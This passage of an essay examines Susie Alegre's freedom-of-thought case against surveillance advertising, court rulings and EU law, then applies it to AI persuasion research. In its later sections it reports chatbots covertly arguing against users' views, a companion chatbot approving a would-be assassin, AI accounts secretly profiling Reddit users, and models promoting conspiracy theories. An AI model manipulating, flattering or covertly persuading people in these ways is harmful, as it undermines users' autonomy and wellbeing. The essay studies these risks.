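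The Council also reasoned differently from Alegre. It weighed the possible benefit of more relevant adverts against constant monitoring of everyone, and found the monitoring disproportionate. It compared a ban with those on asbestos and CFC gases, which had pushed industries towards safer alternatives. This case for a ban doesn't depend on an absolute right or a settled meaning of "thought", but it can be challenged with evidence about harms and benefits, a challenge Alegre designed her argument to avoid.

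Some organisations have since combined the two. A paper for a workshop of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) cites the Norwegian report and applies the three elements of freedom of thought to surveillance advertising. Privacy International's *…it protects our freedom of thought* makes a similar argument about targeted adverts.

### Two attempts to use the argument

Alegre told Walter she knew of only one case in which a constitutional equivalent of freedom of thought had helped strike down a law on political microtargeting. In December 2018 Spain added an article to its electoral law that let parties, during their electoral activities, collect personal data about people's political opinions as long as they offered "adequate safeguards", which the article did not define. The Defensor del Pueblo, Spain's ombudsman, challenged it in March 2019.

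The ombudsman's main complaint concerned data protection, but he also relied on ideological freedom. He argued that people had expressed their opinions for one purpose and parties would use them for another. A party could also combine data from many sources to work out the ideology of someone who had never declared it, although the constitution protects people from having to declare it. The government's lawyer replied that nobody was being forced to declare anything and that the provision was meant to prevent another Cambridge Analytica.

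Spain's Tribunal Constitucional took eleven weeks to rule. In *STC 76/2019, de 22 de mayo de 2019* (2019), it treated data protection as the central issue and the other rights as complementary to it. It annulled the provision, as Jove Villares (2021) explains in *La inconstitucional habilitación a los partidos políticos para recabar datos*. Legislators had not specified the public interest that justified the collection, limited what parties could do with the data, or set out the safeguards themselves. Ideological freedom mattered mainly because data protection helps to secure it, though the court's official headnote mentions its "negative" side, the freedom to keep one's ideology to oneself.

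Alegre is a little generous in describing the case as striking down a law that allowed microtargeting. The ombudsman challenged only the first paragraph of the article. The court was not asked to rule on the second, which lets parties use personal data from websites and other public sources during an election period, or on the paragraph about buying election adverts on social networks. An earlier draft would have banned adverts based on voter profiles unless recipients were told who was responsible and how they had been selected, but parliament dropped it. The challenged paragraph failed because it lacked purposes, limits and safeguards, so a better-drafted law might survive, which would be impossible if the law interfered with an absolute right.

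Alegre was more directly involved in a French case. With a grant from the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports litigation on digital rights, she looked for the country and the facts most likely to produce a good test case. The fund's *Digital practices that violate freedom of thought and opinion* records that she chose mental health websites that share data for targeted advertising. The choice was shrewd, since someone's answers to an online depression test are about as close to inner thoughts as advertising data gets. Because arguments based on freedom of thought were so new, Alegre advised using them to strengthen data protection claims rather than as a separate claim. She wrote a legal opinion to support a complaint by the campaign group Privacy International to the CNIL, the French data protection authority.

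Privacy International's *Complaint against Doctissimo* concerned a popular French health site. The group had found in 2019 that Doctissimo passed users' answers to a depression test directly to other companies, and a second analysis in February 2020 found it still sharing data for marketing. In May 2023 the CNIL fined the company €380,000 for failing to obtain valid consent to collect and use health data and for breaking the rules on cookies. *Health data and use of cookies* (2023), a summary from the European Data Protection Board, lists only GDPR provisions, on matters such as storage, security and sensitive data. Privacy International won, but the case did not advance the freedom-of-thought argument. On these grounds, a site that asked properly for consent could presumably keep using such data.

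### The law as it stands

The EU has gone furthest towards a ban. Quinn (2021) noted in *Banning Surveillance Advertising Could Reshape the Internet* that the first proposal for the Digital Services Act relied on transparency. The version adopted in October 2022 also prohibits online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as political opinions, health, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, and from showing children any adverts based on profiling. The largest platforms must keep public registers of their adverts and the criteria used to target them.

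These rules rest on consumer protection, data protection and the prevention of discrimination. The preamble mentions adverts that appeal to people's vulnerabilities, which is close to Alegre's concern, but the prohibition depends on the type of data, not on the use of someone's inner state. A depression diagnosis is health data, but it is much less clear whether an hour of gloomy scrolling counts, and a score for extraversion probably doesn't. A platform might therefore lawfully use the scrolling or the score to sell gambling to an adult if it met the GDPR's conditions.

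The EU has a stricter regulation for political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025. A campaign may use personal data to target online adverts only if the data came from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to its use specifically for political advertising. Even then, the campaign may not use sensitive data for profiling. These rules would have prohibited Cambridge Analytica's method, because most of the people it profiled had never been asked for consent. The regulation's formal basis is data protection and the internal market, and its stated aims include transparency and fair democratic debate.

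The platforms went further than the regulation required. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political adverts in the EU, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did the same in July 2025, calling the requirements unworkable. These decisions were due to end paid political microtargeting on their services in the EU, along with untargeted political adverts, which nobody had proposed to ban. Neither decision affects unpaid posts, which the platforms' algorithms still select for each user.

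European rulings on Meta's commercial advertising have focused on consent. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that neither Meta's contract with users nor its business interests could justify personalised advertising without consent. That November Meta began asking Europeans to choose between accepting personalised adverts and paying for a version without adverts. In April 2025 the European Commission fined it €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, for not offering a free alternative that used less personal data. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would give users an option with less personalised adverts from January 2026. These measures make consent harder to obtain but still allow the advertising when users consent, whereas Alegre denies that people can sell an absolute right.

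Britain has no comparable ban, but its data protection law lets people object to direct marketing. The campaigner Tanya O'Carroll used that right to sue Meta. In a settlement in March 2025, the company agreed to stop using her personal data to target adverts at her. Later that year, Meta introduced a paid, advert-free subscription for British users.

Members of the US Congress introduced a Banning Surveillance Advertising Act in January 2022 and again in September 2023, but it did not pass either time. Proton, a privacy company that had joined a letter supporting the European campaign, highlighted the bill's restrictions on targeting by race, gender or religion and on using data bought from brokers. The bill would have allowed contextual advertising and targeting by a broad location such as a town, which would have settled some points that Alegre's wording leaves open. Some states have passed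 their own laws. Maryland, for example, prohibits targeted advertising to people under 18. The American measures are based on privacy, civil rights and the protection of children, not on freedom of thought.

### What a ban might cost

The most common objection to a full ban is that surveillance advertising pays for free services. The Norwegian Consumer Council responded by citing publishers that had managed without it. The Dutch broadcaster NPO increased its advertising revenue by up to 79% after moving to contextual adverts, and advertising revenue at the *New York Times* kept growing after the paper stopped serving surveillance adverts to European readers. The Council admitted that other publishers might not be able to repeat this. The figures Ng cites for platforms are less encouraging. Snap, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube lost an estimated 12% of their advertising revenue when Apple began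 letting iPhone users refuse tracking in 2021.

Both sets of figures may be a fair guide to what would happen. A newspaper can sell space beside its travel pages, but a feed of friends' holiday photos and arguments gives advertisers less context to match their adverts to. A ban might therefore move money from social networks to publishers. Ng worries that small platforms could fail if contextual adverts paid less and only the largest companies could afford to stay free.

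Sam Gilbert (2024), in *Good Surveillance?*, written for the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, argues that a ban would hurt users in the Global South. Advertising sold mainly in rich countries pays for services that everyone can use, and he estimates that this redistributes tens of billions of dollars a year to poorer countries. If Meta had to charge users instead, it would need $43.60 per user per year to match its 2021 revenue. He calculates that this would burden a typical user in India 32 times as much as a typical American. Varying the price by country would help, but he expects that Facebook would still become a platform for the affluent, like Netflix.

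His figure assumes that subscriptions would have to replace all of Meta's revenue. The EFF, an American digital rights group, answers this kind of argument by saying that advertisers would go back to the methods they used for centuries before surveillance advertising. If contextual adverts brought in even half as much as the present ones, subscriptions would have far less revenue to replace. Gilbert thinks Meta's shareholders would not accept the loss. He may be right, but they might be even less willing to lose hundreds of millions of users.

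Gilbert also doesn't think surveillance advertising seriously compromises human freedom, which he admits is a minority view. His disagreement with Alegre depends on that judgement more than on the economics. If the practice interferes with an absolute right, as she argues, cheap access to Facebook cannot justify it, but otherwise the cost to poorer users is a serious reason to prefer a milder rule.

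Ng would put transparency first. He calls targeted advertising a "wicked problem", meaning that it involves too many conflicting interests and too little reliable information for any single solution to settle it. The Digital Services Act's registers show which adverts a platform carried and how advertisers targeted them, but not how companies track people and sort them into groups. Ng wants the tracking and sorting to be visible too, so that researchers can measure the harms and benefits before legislators choose a remedy, which might still be a ban. He acknowledges the reply that narrower restrictions leave companies with the same financial reason to collect data. Alegre would add that societies cannot wait for proof that people's thoughts have been manipulated. But she needs much of the same information, because regulators could not enforce her ban without knowing what companies infer about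 people and how they use it.

Ng also reports that after Facebook stopped advertisers from targeting people by sexual orientation in 2018, the Trevor Project, a charity that works to prevent suicide among young LGBTQ people, found that it could no longer reach them with a mental health survey. A charity could use the same data and inference as Alegre's gambling company to find people who seem low at three in the morning and show them a helpline number. Alegre wrote in 2017 that the goal of a manipulative technology is irrelevant, so her ban would have to forbid the helpline advert too, unless a court decided that offering help to someone in distress is not manipulation.

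## How did the argument carry over to persuasion by AI?

Cambridge Analytica could choose which prewritten advert a voter saw, whereas a chatbot writes each message for one reader in response to that person's last reply. Alegre and Shull noted this difference in their 2024 report for CIGI, warning that AI makes it easier to personalise "the creation of the content itself" to exploit people's vulnerabilities.

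Much of Alegre's case against surveillance advertising applies almost unchanged to chatbots. A company infers what someone is thinking or feeling, uses the inference to influence them without saying so, and makes money from both. Chatbot companies also have more revealing material to work with than Facebook Likes. Tech Policy Press' *The battle for cognitive liberty in the age of corporate AI* describes people confiding things to chatbots and AI therapists that they would otherwise put only in a diary. Conversation also raises two worries that adverts hardly did: that people will become attached to the machine, and that they will get out of the habit of thinking for themselves.

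### Companions and dependence

Alegre's second book, *Human Rights, Robot Wrongs*, covers topics from killer robots to automated justice. Rausch's (2024) review, *“Human Rights, Robot Wrongs” by Susie Alegre*, highlights the case of Pierre, a Belgian man who took his own life after becoming emotionally attached to a chatbot called Eliza. Alegre uses such cases to call for clear rules on legal liability and protection of the right not to have one's thoughts manipulated. Her chapter on care robots discusses PARO, a fluffy robotic seal popular in Japanese care homes, whose sensors and microphones record the patients who stroke it.

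Alegre gave more examples in The Breaker's interview *Freedom of thought is freedom from manipulation*. Two American lawsuits concerned adolescents who had formed intense relationships with companion chatbots. One adolescent took his own life, and the other became violent towards their parents. In Britain, a young man broke into Windsor Castle planning to kill the Queen. At his sentencing, the prosecution read out his conversations with an AI "girlfriend", which had responded with approval when he called himself an assassin. Alegre pointed out that a real person might have argued with him, told him to get help or called the police.

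These cases are distressing, but they are weak evidence of manipulation in the sense Alegre used in 2017. The Windsor chatbot agreed with a man who already called himself an assassin, and his case doesn't show that it changed his mind. But it does suggest a danger that adverts seldom pose, because a companion that approves of everything deprives a lonely person of the disagreement a friend would offer. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure whether a machine can argue people out of their opinions, so they provide little evidence about the effects of flattering people for views they already hold.

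When The Breaker asked where support becomes manipulation, Alegre said it was very difficult to know, but then drew a fairly sharp line. She considers "anything that purports to be a replacement for human interaction" manipulative because of how the company presents it, not necessarily because of what it says. This test is easier to apply than the "fact-specific" answer she had given Park, but it differs from her objection to adverts, which concerned the use of insight into a person's mind. A shopping assistant that never pretended to be anyone's friend could still detect a low mood and exploit it, while many users of companion apps know they are talking to software. Alegre replies that vulnerable users may not take a disclaimer seriously, and she thinks it unrealistic to expect built-in guardrails to protect them.

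Her other new worry is that people will become dependent on AI. She told Park that predictive text already limits people's vocabulary, and that people who rely on generative AI may "literally forget how to think" for themselves. She repeated the warning in a September 2024 article for the National Observer, *Freedom is the key to planning in this disinformation age*, comparing AI with satellite navigation, which erodes heavy users' sense of direction. She also cited a 2024 study that pointed to a similar effect on students who relied on generative AI.

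This may turn out to be the more widespread problem, but it fits awkwardly into the right she defends, because a student who lets a chatbot write her essay has not had her thoughts extracted, manipulated or punished. It fits better into the account of the right in *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from ODIHR, the OSCE's human rights office. *Think Again* warns that treating freedom of thought purely as a matter of the forum internum makes it sound passive, when thinking is an activity that needs room. It also lists a fourth attribute of the right, taken from Shaheed: the duty of states to create an environment that enables free thought. A government could meet that duty through schools, libraries and public debate. The duty is a reason to teach children to write without a chatbot, but it would be hard to derive an absolute ban on anything from it.

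### How much does personal data help?

Alegre and Shull wrote in the CIGI report, "The more targeted, the more individualized, the greater the chance of persuasion." The evidence for that claim from experiments on chatbots is mixed.

The best evidence that the argument applies to AI comes from Francesco Salvi and colleagues. For their 2025 study *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 900 Americans debated a set topic online with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some of the opponents, both human and AI, received basic facts about the participant, including age, gender, education and politics. GPT-4 with those facts raised the odds of a participant moving towards its side by 81% compared with a human opponent who lacked them. When GPT-4 did not have the facts, the researchers could not clearly distinguish its performance from a human's. The human debaters gained nothing from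 the same information, so the model seems to have been better at using it.

Larger experiments the same year found that personalisation had a much smaller effect. In one set, 76,977 people talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Giving the model personal information about them added less than one percentage point on average to the change in their attitudes. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it to supply plenty of facts, increased the change considerably. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025) compared four kinds of AI persuasion. All four changed attitudes, but neither microtargeting nor a conversation did much better than a single generic message.

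The larger studies deserve more weight on political arguments, and their results match Tappin and colleagues' finding that a campaign gains little from targeting adverts on more than one fact about a voter. But the researchers mostly learned about their participants from short questionnaires. A companion app that someone has confided in every night for a year has far more information about them, and none of these experiments shows what it could do with that information.

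### More facts, faster

If profiles explain little of AI's persuasiveness, something else must explain most of it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI models against increasingly strong human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that in a control group who had chatted about something non-political.

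| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours' coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, in the first study | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, and the researchers had paid them to prepare. Four were world champions. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In a separate study of real donations to Save the Children, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a fundraising firm.

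The coached debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI averaged 294 words and answered almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the debaters disappeared. Most of its strength in this setting therefore seems to come from the amount of relevant information it can produce, which doesn't require knowing anything about the other person's anxieties. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that they also outperformed standard campaign adverts.

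Alegre's argument applies awkwardly to the most persuasive AI yet measured, which persuades mainly by arguing at length. She designed the argument for a firm that secretly studies a voter and exploits a hidden weakness. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. By his definition, a flood of accurate facts is persuasion, however well it works. Alegre could reply that nobody can inspect 300 words of statistics that arrive in under a second, followed by another 300. One of the factors she and Shull proposed is whether a practice is designed to bypass reason, and overwhelming somebody might count, although a right against being given too much information would be odd.

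### Eight weeks of hidden argument against one open conversation

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla published the most direct test of hidden influence in November 2026, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

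The hidden campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't make people outside a study listen to a whole argument about tax. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) likewise sees no evidence that AI has been as persuasive in the real world as in studies.

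The study is strong evidence on how two realistic ways of using a chatbot to change minds compare, but it did not isolate the effect of secrecy. The covert chatbot could argue only when its user happened to raise the policy, which may not have been often, while the open one spent a whole conversation on it. The result therefore doesn't show that secrecy makes persuasion weaker, or settle whether the same argument works better when people don't know its purpose.

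Other studies address that question more directly and partly support Alegre and Shull, who wrote that people are "not so easily taken in" when an attempt to manipulate them is obvious. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers showed some participants a card before the chat that said the chatbot was meant to persuade them and reproduced its instructions word for word. Banners also stayed above and below the message window throughout. The disclosure reduced persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief general warning before the conversation also gave some protection. By contrast, Carrella and colleagues' pop-up warnings had not reduced the advantage of personality-matched adverts.

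Telling people only that they are dealing with a machine does not seem to have the same effect. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment on more than 1,500 Americans in which such labels made no difference to how persuasive a message was, although most participants believed the labels. In conversation, thinking that the other party is an AI may even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with an AI that the researchers described as either an AI or a human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more.

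Tomaino's result counts against Alegre's claim that the line is crossed when technology makes people feel they are talking to a human. An AI can be more persuasive when it is disclosed as AI than when it is presented as human, at least about exercise. Presenting it as human may still be wrong, and may matter more for emotional attachment than for argument. But for persuasion, Shaheed's criterion looks more useful, since it concerns whether the intended influence is concealed, not whether people recognise a machine.

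### Which chatbot would violate the right?

Alegre does not discuss the November experiment in her interviews and articles on AI, so the following is inferred from her published views and Shaheed's four criteria. In a hypothetical case, a company offers both persuasive chatbots to the public, and the open one announces its purpose at the start.

| Criterion | The open chatbot | The covert chatbot |
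|---|---|---|
| Consent | Users who know its purpose and carry on have arguably agreed | Users agreed to an assistant, not to a campaign |
| Concealment | None, if it also says who is paying | Complete |
| Unequal power | It has far more facts and produces them much faster | The same, and the company secretly decides which view to attack |
| Harm | A large change of opinion, which need not be a harm | A very small change, but Alegre treats manipulation as a harm in itself |

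The covert chatbot, which moved opinion by 1 point, would very probably violate the right as Alegre understands it, while the open one, which moved opinion by 21 points, probably would not. That is consistent with her view that the attempt alone is enough to violate the right, but it means the right offers little help to someone who mainly fears that AI will swing elections. The size of the effect matters a great deal to that person, and limits on campaign spending or equal access to the best models might do more good.

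A small effect can also matter. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and a company that shifted all their views on a policy by one point could decide a close vote without anyone noticing. A campaign of open conversations, by contrast, would first have to attract an audience.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and participants trusted AI more after the conversations that promoted a conspiracy. Instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead. Alegre told Park that people who cannot get reliable information cannot think freely, and that distorted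 information can amount to manipulation. On this view, a chatbot could tell someone it wanted to change their mind and still violate their right to freedom of thought by misleading them. But that makes content central, and she has usually called arguments about content red herrings.

Covert influence may still be strong outside politics, despite the weak result there. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 233 people on financial and emotional decisions, such as what to buy and how to handle a conflict, and found that they were susceptible to manipulation by AI. The study is small, but its result is plausible because people who ask a chatbot which product to buy have often not made up their minds and have chosen to ask for its advice.

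One covert experiment comes closer to Alegre's fears than any laboratory study because it combined inference, concealment and impersonation. Researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts post arguments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, without telling the forum's users. In one version, a second model guessed each person's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. The users had not invited arguments from AI systems that had profiled them first. The researchers abandoned the project after an outcry, and *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics the accounts used.

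### Adverts in chatbots and the AI Act

Companies have also begun to use chatbots for advertising. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise adverts on its platforms, though not at first in the EU or Britain. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said it would label the adverts, keep them separate from the answers and not place them near sensitive subjects such as health or politics. Anthropic said the same month that its chatbot, Claude, would not carry adverts.

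Alegre's tent example helps to distinguish these cases. A tent advert shown to someone who asks ChatGPT about campsites is contextual if the company chose it from that question alone. When users left personalisation on, OpenAI's system could also draw on their past chats, which makes it surveillance advertising, with more intimate data than any camping website has. The more serious possibility is that an advertiser might pay to influence the answer itself, which OpenAI promised would not happen. If some company did this secretly, its chatbot would resemble the covert one in the November study, but would promote tents or loans instead of an economic policy.

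Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also prohibits AI that distorts behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Under both prohibitions, the distorting effect is enough, so a regulator need not prove that a company meant to manipulate anyone. But the system must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Act's preamble states that common and legitimate commercial practices, including lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

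Unlike Alegre's argument, the Act's prohibition requires significant harm. It might not cover the covert chatbot in the November study, because a one-point change in opinion about an economic policy is hard to call a significant harm to anybody. Applying it to the open chatbot would be harder still, since that chatbot deceives nobody. The prohibition fits the companion cases better, because a death is plainly a significant harm and a teenager's age is one of the listed vulnerabilities, although an adult's loneliness is not obviously one.

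Alegre regards emotion recognition as an attempt to read minds, and she told Park that the Act bans it in schools and workplaces. She did not discuss the manipulation ban or adverts in chatbots in that interview or in the later one with The Breaker.

ODIHR leaves open when interference with the mind calls for absolute protection and when the qualified right to privacy would be enough. Its brief lists criteria from work by Ligthart and Naomi van de Pol, including how severely an interference affects the mind, whether it bypasses people's control over their own thoughts, and how vulnerable they are. By those criteria, the case for absolute protection is much stronger against an AI companion that deepens a depressed teenager's despair than against a chatbot that slips in a remark about tax policy.

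When The Breaker asked Alegre where regulation should start, she said the main gap was access to justice, because many people cannot afford to enforce the rights they already have. Legal aid alone would not help the targets of covert persuasion, because they, like her hypothetical Remain supporter, would not know they had a case.
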